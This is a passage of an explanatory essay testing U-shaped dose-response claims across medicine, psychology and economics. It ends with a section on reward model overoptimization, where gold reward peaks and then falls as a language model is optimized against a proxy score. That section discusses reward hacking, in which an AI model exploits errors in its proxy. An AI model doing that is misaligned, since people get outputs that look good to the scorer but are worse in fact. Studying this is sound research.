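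These trials contradict the claim that aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 raises cardiovascular risk in similar patients. The J-curve in the patient data most likely came from illness that lowered blood pressure. Average systolic pressure in SPRINT's intensive group was about 121, so cardiovascular risk could still rise at 100. The lower target also caused more fainting and kidney injury, so choosing a target partly means weighing those harms against the cardiovascular benefit.

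### A genetic method that created false curves

Ordinary Mendelian randomization estimates one average effect. To find the shape of a curve, researchers have to divide people by their level of exposure, and this can undo the randomization.

The most prominent failure concerned vitamin D. *Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* (Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the genes of 386,406 people. Vitamin D had no effect on deaths overall, but in people with a deficiency, an increase of 10 nanomoles per liter of blood appeared to cut the odds of death by 31 percent. The claimed curve fell and then leveled off rather than forming a U, but the same method produced U-shaped curves elsewhere.

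Genes affect measured vitamin D, so the researchers could not sort people by it directly. They used the residual method, which subtracts the part of each person's vitamin D level that their genes predict and sorts people by what is left. This works only if the genes have the same effect on everyone's vitamin D.

Suppose instead that favorable genes add 10 units on average but only 2 in people with low levels. A carrier who would have had 30 units without them has 32. The method subtracts 10, leaving 22, and puts this person in the group below 25. The noncarriers in that group have actual levels below 25. People with more vitamin D tend to be healthier for other reasons, so the carriers in the group die less often than the noncarriers, and the difference is mistakenly attributed to their genes.

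Burgess (2023) showed in *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates* that, in the British data, the genes' effect on vitamin D was five times larger in the highest tenth of people than in the lowest. Burgess, one of the original researchers, tried the newer doubly-ranked method, which sorts people into small sets with similar genes, then forms the lowest group from the person with the least vitamin D in each set. With this method, the odds ratio for death in the lowest tenth went from 0.71 to 0.97, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.25.

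In the original results, the odds ratios for death were 0.69, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.92, from the lowest vitamin D group to the highest. The ratio for the whole population was 0.99, which was a warning sign because an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. The journal retracted the paper and published a revised version, in which Sofianopoulou and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect at any level of vitamin D. The *European Heart Journal* has also retracted a similar paper, according to *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, a 2026 review.

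The correction also weakened a J-curve between body weight and risk of death. With the residual method, risk was lowest at a body mass index of about 25. Burgess, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with the newer method in *Body mass index and all-cause mortality in HUNT and UK biobank studies*. In the UK Biobank data, risk was roughly flat up to an index of 25, with some indication of higher risk below 20.

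The newer method may not be reliable either. In *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on negative controls, which are outcomes that the exposure can't affect. In one group, the doubly-ranked method produced the result that an ordinary increase in LDL cholesterol makes people 5.7 years older. It also suggested that lowering cholesterol prevents the most heart attacks in people whose cholesterol is already low, the opposite of what randomized trials show. Hamilton and colleagues asked researchers to stop publishing such analyses until someone shows that the methods work. In follow-up simulations by Hamilton and colleagues (2025), both methods produced false effects when the genes' influence varied between people and there was unmeasured confounding.

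This matters for alcohol too, because Biddinger and colleagues used the residual method for their curve and Kassaw and colleagues used the doubly-ranked method. The evidence of average harm doesn't depend on either method.

Alignment researchers can make a similar mistake by grouping training runs by the KL divergence they reached instead of the penalty assigned to them.

### Two deaths among strenuous joggers

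*Dose of Jogging and Long-Term Mortality* (Schnohr et al., 2015) reported a U-shaped relation between jogging dose and mortality in the Copenhagen City Heart Study, which followed 1,098 healthy joggers and a larger group of nonjoggers. Light joggers died at 0.22 times the rate of sedentary nonjoggers (interval 0.10 to 0.47), moderate joggers at 0.66 times (0.32 to 1.38) and strenuous joggers at 1.97 times (0.48 to 8.14). There were only about 40 strenuous joggers, and two of them died.

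Critics pointed out that the last interval runs from half the death rate of sedentary people to eight times that rate, which is too wide to support the claim that hard running is as dangerous as no exercise. But a U-shape requires a comparison between strenuous and light joggers, and the published figures imply that strenuous joggers died at nine times the rate of light joggers. If the two groups had the same death rate, about 0.2 deaths would be expected among strenuous joggers. Two or more deaths would then occur about 2 percent of the time, which looks significant, but one or more would occur about 20 percent of the time. The evidence for the rise therefore depends on a single death, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the light joggers' rate or the many possible definitions of "strenuous".

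Larger studies have found something closer to a plateau. A running study described in *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* divided runners into fifths by how much they ran. The four lower fifths had equal reductions in mortality, and the top fifth did slightly worse, though this was only a trend. Mandsager, Harb and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Cardiorespiratory Fitness With Long-term Mortality Among Adults*, tested 122,007 patients on treadmills and found the lowest death rate among the fittest, with no upper limit to the benefit. This is only indirect evidence, because fitness isn't the same as hours of running and good health makes people fitter.

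The Copenhagen study had too few extreme runners to show whether extreme running is harmful. *Can too much exercise kill you?*, a 2026 review, still describes the study's result as a U-shaped association.

### Hormone-disrupting chemicals

Toxicologists traditionally look for a dose with no visible harm and set the safe limit well below it. This assumes that a lower dose is never more harmful. Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, argued that the assumption fails for chemicals that interfere with hormones. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, cite hundreds of studies that report non-monotonic curves, which change direction as the dose increases.

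A chemical's effect could plausibly change direction as the dose rises. *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, a 2012 review, reports that bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, binds to several kinds of hormone receptor and alters how the body makes its own hormones. Different effects could dominate at different doses. But small animal studies that measure many outcomes will also show some changes of direction by chance.

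Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, proposed criteria for grading the evidence. Beausoleil and colleagues (2016) then applied six checkpoints in a review for EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority. A curve passes only if the answer to every question is no:

- Could it be random variation around a flat line?
- Could it be random variation around a monotone curve?
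- Does it depend on one outlying dose group?
- Is the effect in either direction smaller than 5 percent?
- Is the curve too steep to be biologically realistic?
- Does it change direction more than once?

The journal version, by Varret and colleagues (2018), reports that 10 of 179 sets of animal data passed all six checks. Each set had at least five dose groups plus a control group. The reviewers had searched for studies with signs of non-monotonicity, so the result shows that few of these candidates passed basic checks, not how common such curves are in general. The 10 that passed still need replication.

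EFSA's *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (2021) assessed whether a known biological process could explain each data set that had passed five or six checkpoints. One that passed all six covered the effect of DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, on a hormone-producing enzyme in rats. Such an effect may be real but harmless, so a regulator also has to know whether the change leads to disease.

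CLARITY-BPA was an attempt to settle the dispute for one chemical, BPA. A US government laboratory gave rats five doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and shared animals and tissue with university laboratories. *A Two-Year Toxicology Study of Bisphenol A in Sprague-Dawley Rats* (Camacho et al., 2019) reports the government's part. In rats that received BPA only early in life, malignant mammary tumors were significantly more common at the lowest dose but not at the higher ones. The government scientists gave this finding little weight because it appeared in only one dose group and they had made many comparisons. Heindel and colleagues (2020) combined results from the university laboratories and concluded that BPA has effects at low doses and that many of the dose-response curves are non-monotonic.

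Either a non-monotonic curve or chance could produce a tumor increase at the lowest dose alone. Only a new experiment, with mammary tumors specified in advance as the outcome, could distinguish between these explanations.

Regulators have acted on BPA without resolving whether its dose-response curve is non-monotonic. In 2023, EFSA cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000 because of effects on the immune system in mice, and the European Union has since banned BPA from most food packaging. For hormone disruptors in general, a few non-monotonic curves are well supported, but chance and isolated dose groups could account for many of the others.

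### Anticoagulants, where both sides held up

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can develop blood clots that travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Warfarin prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, which is about 1 in untreated people and rises as blood takes longer to clot. The usual target is 2 to 3.

Researchers measured the risks of stroke and bleeding separately. *An Analysis of the Lowest Effective Intensity of Prophylactic Anticoagulation* (Hylek et al., 1996) compared warfarin patients who had strokes caused by clots with similar patients who did not. Relative to an INR of 2.0, the odds of a stroke were twice as high at 1.7, 3.3 times as high at 1.5 and 6 times as high at 1.3. *Advanced Age, Anticoagulation Intensity, and Risk for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Fang et al., 2004) found that the odds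 of bleeding inside the skull were 4.6 times as high at an INR of 3.5 to 3.9 as in the target range of 2 to 3. The odds of bleeding were no lower below 2 than in the target range, so going below the target raises the risk of stroke without clearly reducing the risk of bleeding.

Those two studies were observational, but randomized trials also found harm at both low and high intensity. In 1996, the SPAF III trial compared the standard target with a low dose of warfarin plus aspirin in 1,044 high-risk patients. Strokes and other clots occurred at 1.9 percent a year with the standard target and 7.9 percent with the low dose. The SPIRIT trial (1997) aimed for an INR of 3 to 4.5 in people who had had a minor stroke or a warning of one. It stopped early after 53 major bleeds on the anticoagulant, compared with 6 on aspirin. SPIRIT tested a different group of patients and had no arm with a moderate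 INR, so it is better evidence that high intensity is dangerous than of where the best value lies.

Weighing clots against bleeds gives only a trade-off optimum. But bleeding in the brain is also a kind of stroke, and total strokes have an interior minimum because clots cause more strokes as intensity falls and bleeding causes more as it rises.

A recent trial shows why researchers still need to measure both bleeding and clotting when the drug changes. Asundexian blocks a different step in clotting than apixaban, a standard anticoagulant, and its developers hoped it would prevent strokes with less bleeding. *Asundexian versus Apixaban in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Piccini et al., 2025) compared the two drugs in 14,810 patients. Major bleeding was about two-thirds lower with asundexian, but strokes and other clots were nearly four times as common, and the trial ended early.

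## What happened to such claims in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists can rarely run trials as large as those on blood pressure, and they mostly reanalyze existing data. In several well-known cases, the supposed decline beyond the best middle value depends on very few observations.

### The Yerkes–Dodson law

The most famous inverted U in psychology is the Yerkes–Dodson law, which in its popular form holds that people perform best when moderately aroused, meaning alert but not stressed. The law is named after Yerkes and Dodson, who trained 40 mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where the mice got an electric shock (*The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, 1908). They gave each mouse ten tests a day and counted how many it took before the mouse stopped making mistakes. They varied the strength of the shock and made the task easier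 or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

| Task | Shock strengths tested | Mice at each strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | About 300 units, the middle one |
| Difficult | 4 | 2 | 195 units, in between |

Yerkes and Dodson began with a task of medium difficulty. They expected mice to learn faster as the shock got stronger, until it became harmful, and were surprised to find an inverted U, with learning fastest at an intermediate shock. They were surprised again when the strongest shock worked best on an easy task. They guessed that difficulty explained the difference, so they made the task much harder, and an intermediate shock again worked best. This third experiment therefore tested a prediction, although with only eight mice.

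Yerkes and Dodson reported no statistical tests, but a rough one is possible for the medium task. By their account, every mouse given the strong shock learned more slowly than every mouse given the medium one. With four mice in each group, chance would produce this result only one time in 70. But they trained the mice in pairs that shared a cage and took turns in the apparatus, so the two mice in a pair may not be independent observations. If each pair counts as one observation, there are only two at each strength, and chance would produce the same result one time in six. On the difficult task, they trained only one pair at each strength, so the data can't show how much pairs differ by chance.

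Teigen (2017) reports in *En artikkel for alle årstider* that Bäumler reanalyzed the original data in 1994 and found only doubtful support for the reported effects.

The experiment didn't measure arousal or stress. *Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how later writers adapted the law to the theories of their time. They replaced the strength of the shock with punishment, motivation, drive, arousal, stress or anxiety, and the speed of learning with performance, coping, problem solving or memory. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces the single curve to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who in 1955 drew one inverted U relating arousal to performance, without citing the mouse experiment. From the 1960s on, other researchers called Hebb's curve the Yerkes–Dodson law. Most textbooks dropped the result from the easy task, where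 the strongest shock worked best.

Criticism did little to stop this. Teigen checked how researchers had used his 1994 article, which more than 200 publications had cited by then. Only a minority had cited it correctly. Many cited it as evidence that an optimal level of arousal exists, and about nine in ten overlooked that the original law described several curves with different peaks.

The popular version is also hard to refute. The psychologist Peter Hancock remarked that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". Because the popular version doesn't specify where the peak lies, a defender can place motivated people who perform better on the rising side and anxious people who perform worse on the falling side.

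The original version, in which the best level depends on difficulty, has done better in later tests. In 1957, Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water. The rats under the most stress learned an easy task fastest, but an intermediate level of stress was best for a harder task. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* also lists replications in cats and people.

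Recent studies of arousal often measure the pupil, which widens as arousal increases. The University of Amsterdam's *Peak performance uncovering the neural mechanisms behind a century old psychological law* (2024) describes an experiment in which people made decisions about sights and sounds. They did best when their pupil size indicated a middle level of arousal. The announcement calls this compelling support for the law but calls the earlier evidence mixed.

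The shape of the curve in such studies can depend on which variables researchers control for and what they measure. In *Pupil Diameter Tracks Lapses of Attention*, which tested 28 people, attention and pupil size both declined during the session, so their relationship looked linear. It became U-shaped only after the researchers controlled for how long people had been working. In the mouse study *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, the chance of being in the best-performing state had an inverted-U relationship with pupil size but rose steadily with facial movement.

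These pupil studies observed arousal as it varied naturally, so whatever changed it may also have affected performance. They give some support to an inverted U for attention over short periods, but not to the advice in management books that employers should put workers under moderate stress. *From law to folklore* examined the evidence for the law as those books present it and found that evidence inadequate.

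### Too much talent

*The Too-Much-Talent Effect* (Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues, 2014), the paper on sports teams from the first section, made a more precise prediction than the Yerkes–Dodson law does. It argued that star players compete with one another for status and so coordinate less well. Too many stars should therefore hurt teams in soccer and basketball but not in baseball, where players depend less on one another.

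Swaab and colleagues used 415 records of national soccer teams from two World Cup qualifying periods and defined talent as the share of players who belonged to elite clubs. For basketball, they used 297 NBA team-seasons and counted a player as talented if he was in the top third for estimated wins added to his team. The squared term was significant in both sports. They had predicted that the fitted curve for baseball would not turn downward, and it did not.

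Few teams had enough elite players to test whether talent becomes harmful at high levels. On the average soccer team, 7 percent of players were elite, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The curve fitted without control variables peaks at about 60 percent, more than three standard deviations above the average.

In the two-lines reanalysis that Nelson and Simonsohn reported, only the decline in basketball held up (p = .026), and later work did not reproduce it. In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the data for the same ten seasons. Their parabola peaked at 52 percent talented players, and only 27 of the 297 team-seasons lay beyond that point. They used the newer two-lines test and found the second line was flat.

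The two basketball results probably differ because the 2014 version split the data at the parabola's peak, so a few extreme teams determined the second slope. A decline that appears with one reasonable breakpoint but not another is weak evidence.

Gula and colleagues also collected data on 1,417 team-seasons from 64 NBA seasons. The squared term was again highly significant (p < .001), although only 13 team-seasons lay beyond the peak. But the second of the two lines rose significantly (p = .013). Along that line, a team with 10 percentage points more talented players won about 3 percentage points more of its games. A curve that rises and gradually flattens, such as a logarithm, usually fitted the data better than a parabola. The second line gives only an average slope, so too much talent could still hurt the few most talented teams, but these data provide no good evidence that it does.

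*Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) repeated the test on 780 team-seasons from seven European soccer leagues. The second line rose significantly under each of the three usual definitions of a talented player. A straight line described the relationship well, so talent didn't even have diminishing returns in these data. However, the data came from clubs, and the original claim was about national teams.

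All these studies measured talent in leagues in a way that may favor a rising curve. They rated players on the same season in which they counted the team's wins, and a player's statistics usually look better when the team is winning. In the European data, the share of talented players correlated so highly with team success (up to 0.88) that the two measures may partly capture the same thing. Rating players on earlier seasons would be a fairer test. For now, the evidence from both sports strongly supports the first half of the claim but not the second.

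### Other claims in psychology

Simonsohn applied the two-lines test to two more published psychology papers that had used a quadratic to support an inverted U. In both, the initial rise was highly significant but the later fall was not close to significant. The inverted U was incidental to the main argument of one of these papers. Kievit's two U-shapes, mentioned earlier, passed the test on both sides.

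In 2017, Przybylski and Weinstein published a much larger, preregistered study of screen time among about 120,000 English adolescents. They used quadratic regression to test whether well-being is highest at moderate levels of screen use. They reported inverted U-shapes, but the differences in well-being were small.

In a sample of that size, even a tiny curvature is statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more than its p-value. The study also observed screen use instead of assigning it. Adolescents who never use a phone or play games may differ from their classmates in health, income or friendships, just as nondrinkers differ from light drinkers. Orben and Przybylski reported in 2019 that technology use accounts for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, but that figure measures the overall association and doesn't show whether well-being peaks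 at moderate use.

### Competition and innovation

In a 2005 economics paper that Gelman reanalyzed, Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived an inverted U between competition and innovation from two opposing effects. When firms have similar technology, more competition gives each a stronger reason to get ahead of the others. When one firm is far ahead, more competition reduces what the others would gain by catching up. They tested this on British industries, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, with more weight for frequently cited patents.

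The published data contain 354 records, one per industry and year, from 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, Gelman first fitted a quadratic to all of them without adjusting for industry. With Poisson regression, the kind the original paper used, the squared term was 3.0 standard errors from zero. But that method assumes much less noise than these data contain. When Gelman allowed for the extra noise, the term was only 0.9 standard errors from zero.

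The curvature became significant again when he adjusted for each industry's average level of patenting. This adjusted analysis is more sensible because industries differ greatly in how much they patent for reasons unrelated to competition. His more flexible model, described earlier, also supported the decline.

In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, Gelman (2025) points out that this conclusion depends on assuming the curve has the same shape in every industry. Under that assumption, his model gives a probability of over 99 percent that the curve rises and then falls. He notes that fitting a separate curve to each industry would not produce the inverted U, because the data are too sparse. There are also few observations at high levels of competition, so a couple of industries largely determine the decline.

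The 99 percent is probably too high even if the shape is the same everywhere. After adjusting for industry and year, the model treats the records as independent. Patenting in one industry tends to be similar from one year to the next, so 22 years of data from 17 industries contain less information than 354 independent observations would.

Data from other countries have not settled the question. In 2013, the economist Hashmi found less innovation where there was more competition in US data. He modified Aghion's theory so that it could produce either the British or the American result, depending on how close firms are to one another technologically. To explain both results, the modified theory requires British firms to be more closely matched than American ones, and he found support for this in the data. That makes the explanation more credible than one invented only to fit the new result.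 Still, Hashmi acknowledges that the results may differ because the two countries' data and samples differ.

*Competition & Innovation* (2014) followed US manufacturing industries for more than two decades and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Hashmi, finding no sign in either patents or productivity growth that competition reduces innovation. The inverted U therefore reasonably describes one British data set, but there is little reason to expect it in another country or with another measure of innovation.

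### Finance and pollution

Both of the next two claims come from comparisons between countries, where many things change together as incomes rise.

Arcand, Berkes and Panizza argued in *Too Much Finance?* that a larger financial sector helps an economy grow until lending to households and businesses reaches about 100 percent of national income, and slows growth beyond that. They fitted a quadratic and checked the slopes at both ends of the data range with Lind and Mehlum's test.

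In 2015, William Cline objected that the same kind of regression also finds that having too many doctors, telephones or research technicians slows economic growth. Few people think that extra doctors do this. Rich countries have more of all these things and tend to grow more slowly than poor countries that are catching up. If growth depends only on income, and slows more sharply among the richest countries than the regression's adjustment for income allows, anything that rises with income can pick up the remaining slowdown and appear harmful at high levels. As with alcohol, a test of the slopes can't detect this error.

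Arcand and colleagues published a reply disputing the objection. Cline's examples show that this kind of regression can produce a convincing "too much" result for something that does no damage, though they don't prove that large financial sectors are harmless. The doctors and telephones work as negative controls, like the outcomes that Hamilton and colleagues used to test the genetic methods from the previous section. Anyone who claims a threshold for finance needs to explain why the method should be trusted there when it fails for doctors.

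The environmental Kuznets curve is the claim that pollution rises as a country develops and then falls once it is rich enough. Economists first reported it for several air pollutants in the early 1990s. In 2002, Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson reexamined the evidence with corrected and extended data and found that the curve's shape was sensitive to small changes in the data and to reasonable changes in the regression. In a 2004 review of the field, David Stern concluded that the statistical evidence for the curve was weak.

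Some kinds of pollution have clearly fallen in rich countries, often after governments regulated them. But a fall in one country doesn't show that income caused it, or that pollution in other countries will start falling at the same income. The turning point may also lie beyond the incomes observed so far, as in the earlier sulfur dioxide example.

### Which half of each claim survived

The table compares the two sides of each curve.

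| Claim | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Shock or stress and learning, difficult tasks | Supported in small animal studies | Supported in small animal studies |
| Talent in basketball | Clear rise | No decline in the larger data |
| Talent in soccer | Clear rise | No significant decline with two lines |
| Simonsohn's two other psychology cases | Clear rise | No significant reversal |
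| Kievit's two U-shapes | Significant | Significant |
| Screen time and well-being | Small rise reported | Small decline reported |
| Competition and innovation, Britain | Rise | Decline, if all industries share one curve |
| Competition and innovation, US | No rise in Hashmi's data | Decline in Hashmi's data, disputed by a later study |
| Credit and economic growth | Rise reported | Decline reported, cause disputed |
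| Income and pollution | Depends on data and method | Depends on data and method |

When only one half of a claim held up, it was usually the first half, that more is better up to a point. This happened in the four cases about talent and in Simonsohn's retests, where the data also established that the relationship was curved, but not that still more did harm. Hashmi's result is the exception, since it showed only the harm.

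We can't tell from these cases how often published U-shapes are wrong. Most of the cases are famous, and several are included because someone doubted them and published a reanalysis. A claim that nobody challenged, or that passed a private check, would be much less likely to appear in the table. The surveys of published work mentioned earlier don't give a rate either, because they covered how researchers argued for and tested U-shapes, not whether the U-shapes were correct. To estimate how many are correct, someone would have to take a random sample of published U-shapes, get the data and test both sides of each curve.

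## Claims about KL penalties and optimization pressure

The best-supported claims of this kind in alignment research concern how hard to optimize a model against an imperfect score. The proxy reward is the score developers optimize, and the gold reward is the score they treat as the true measure of quality. As optimization gets stronger, the gold reward often rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

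The strength of the KL penalty and the amount of optimization are different settings, so the pattern for optimization is not by itself a reason to use a moderate penalty. The evidence that a middle setting works best is much weaker for the penalty than for the amount of optimization.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Human ratings are too expensive for an experiment that needs thousands of precise measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

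They increased the pressure through best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This requires no further training of the language model, and the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grows as training continues.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

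- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model, in standard deviations. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-n formula is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

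| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Going from 147 answers to 1,000 loses only 0.05 standard deviations, so a team that stopped at 1,000 would see nearly a plateau.

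In reinforcement learning, a small error in the constants can move the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. If β is really 0.36, the peak is at about 35. The same change in β moves the best-of-n peak only from 1.6 to 1.9.

Both formulas turn downward whenever β is positive, so a good fit can't show that the gold reward falls, just as a fitted parabola can't. The better evidence is that the measured scores fell. Gao and colleagues also chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Few of the claims in the previous two sections had this kind of support.

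The result is limited because the gold reward is a model's score for average quality, not a misbehavior rate. The peak also depends on the method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. However, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in performance for methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models of three sizes with three such methods and seven penalty weights, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their initial versions.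 With one method, IPO, the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all.

When Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula and a parabola in KL to these win rates, the formula had half the error. A parabola in d did about as well as the formula, so most of the improvement came from taking the square root, and the comparison doesn't test whether win rates decline. The decline persisted when the team corrected for length during training, so it didn't come only from models learning to write longer summaries.

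Many descriptions of overoptimization don't require a decline in true quality. Rafailov and colleagues describe true quality that "plateaus or even deteriorates", and Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that it "plateaus or degrades". Quality that rises and then plateaus never falls, so a paper can report overoptimization in this sense without having found that an intermediate setting is best.

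### What makes the gold reward turn

Random noise in the proxy reward is not enough to explain why gold reward declines under strong optimization. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, however strong the optimization. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this and conclude that the decline they observed must have some other cause.

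In best-of-n sampling, if the gold reward eventually falls as n grows, the cause must be at the top of the proxy's ranking. The selected answer's percentile u in that ranking, from 0 to 1, has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If, at the very top, answers with higher proxy scores have lower gold rewards, the gold reward must eventually fall.

For example, suppose an answer's gold reward is u − 0.5u²⁰. It rises with the proxy score until about the 89th percentile and then drops steeply. The average gold reward of the selected answer is

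n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20)

This is 0.48 for a single answer, 0.75 for the best of eight, and 0.57 for the best of 100. The proxy ranks most answers correctly, but the one it ranks highest out of 100 is nearly always one it has misranked.

Researchers can therefore check the mechanism separately from the curve by testing whether, among the answers with the highest proxy scores, gold reward falls as the proxy score rises. They can also intervene, as Ono and colleagues did by training models with a method that gives less weight to answers when a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages them. Reward hacking decreased, as one would expect if unreliable proxy scores were causing it.

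### A theorem about turning points

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem about the shape of these curves. It covers best-of-n and other methods in which a single parameter shifts the selection toward answers with higher proxy scores. In technical terms, the selection probabilities must be strictly totally positive of order 2, and their score function must increase with the proxy score. The gold reward must also be bounded. According to the theorem, the average gold reward then either never changes direction or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four cases:

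- The gold reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which the paper calls reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which the paper calls reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

The stated conditions are too weak, though. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and for those between the 80th and 95th percentiles, and 0 for the rest. The average gold reward for best-of-n is 0.5ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. It falls from 0.65 at n = 1 to 0.467 at n = 4, rises to 0.500 at n = 8, then falls again. The proof uses a rule about how often a fixed function changes sign, but applies it to a function that varies with the parameter.

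The conclusion holds if gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases. That is plausible for a proxy that is reliable over most of its range and wrong at the top, but a team has to check it. Even if the condition holds, the theorem doesn't rule out a monotone curve, so the team still has to measure both sides of the intermediate setting.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best amount of optimization. They first collect proxy and gold scores for a sample of answers. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the value of n at which the slope of the average gold reward is zero. For the formula n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20), the slope is zero at n = 7.8, which rounds to 8.

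In the counterexample, the same search could stop at the low point near n = 4, although the best choice is n = 1. Calculating the average gold reward at every n from the same sample avoids this problem and takes almost no extra computation. The team still needs gold scores, which could come from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every answer and so can't replace the proxy.

In one of the paper's two experiments, the researchers built in the decline by making gold reward fall as proxy reward rose among the top-scoring answers. In the other, more informative experiment, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences, with and without label noise, using four seeds per condition. In runs where gold reward rose and then fell, tuning the amount of optimization avoided the decline.

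### A ceiling on the gain is not a decline

A proxy trained on more data should tolerate more optimization. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate that the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the proxy and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed of the optimized model from the original.

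Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. A KL divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed about √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the quality of any others, so the gain also can't exceed about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

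Extra data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent. Doubling √log M would require M⁴ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M, and 57.1 percent for M. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better. These results strongly support diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain.

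This law puts a ceiling on the gold reward that any method could achieve. Gold reward could level off at that ceiling without falling, so the law is not evidence that too much optimization does harm, although the paper warns that increasing K faster than log M risks overoptimization.

In the paper's theory, the gold reward can't fall as K grows. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The optimized model's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, and neither can fall because a larger K only gives the optimizer more options. Real proxies are worse than the ideal one, and any decline in gold reward must come from their systematic errors.

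The experiments don't fill the gap, because the analysis keeps only the highest gold reward for each amount of data. It would treat two proxies with the same peak gold reward as equal, even if gold reward collapsed past the peak for one and stayed level for the other.

### Distance from the starting model is not penalty strength

All of these curves relate gold reward to the amount of optimization, usually measured by KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, researchers control this divergence indirectly, by choosing a penalty weight and a training length.

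Suppose gold reward depends only on divergence and follows the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5. A team trains three models for the same number of steps:

| Penalty | KL divergence at the end | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.16 |
| Moderate | 7 | 1.36 |
| Strong | 1 | 1.00 |

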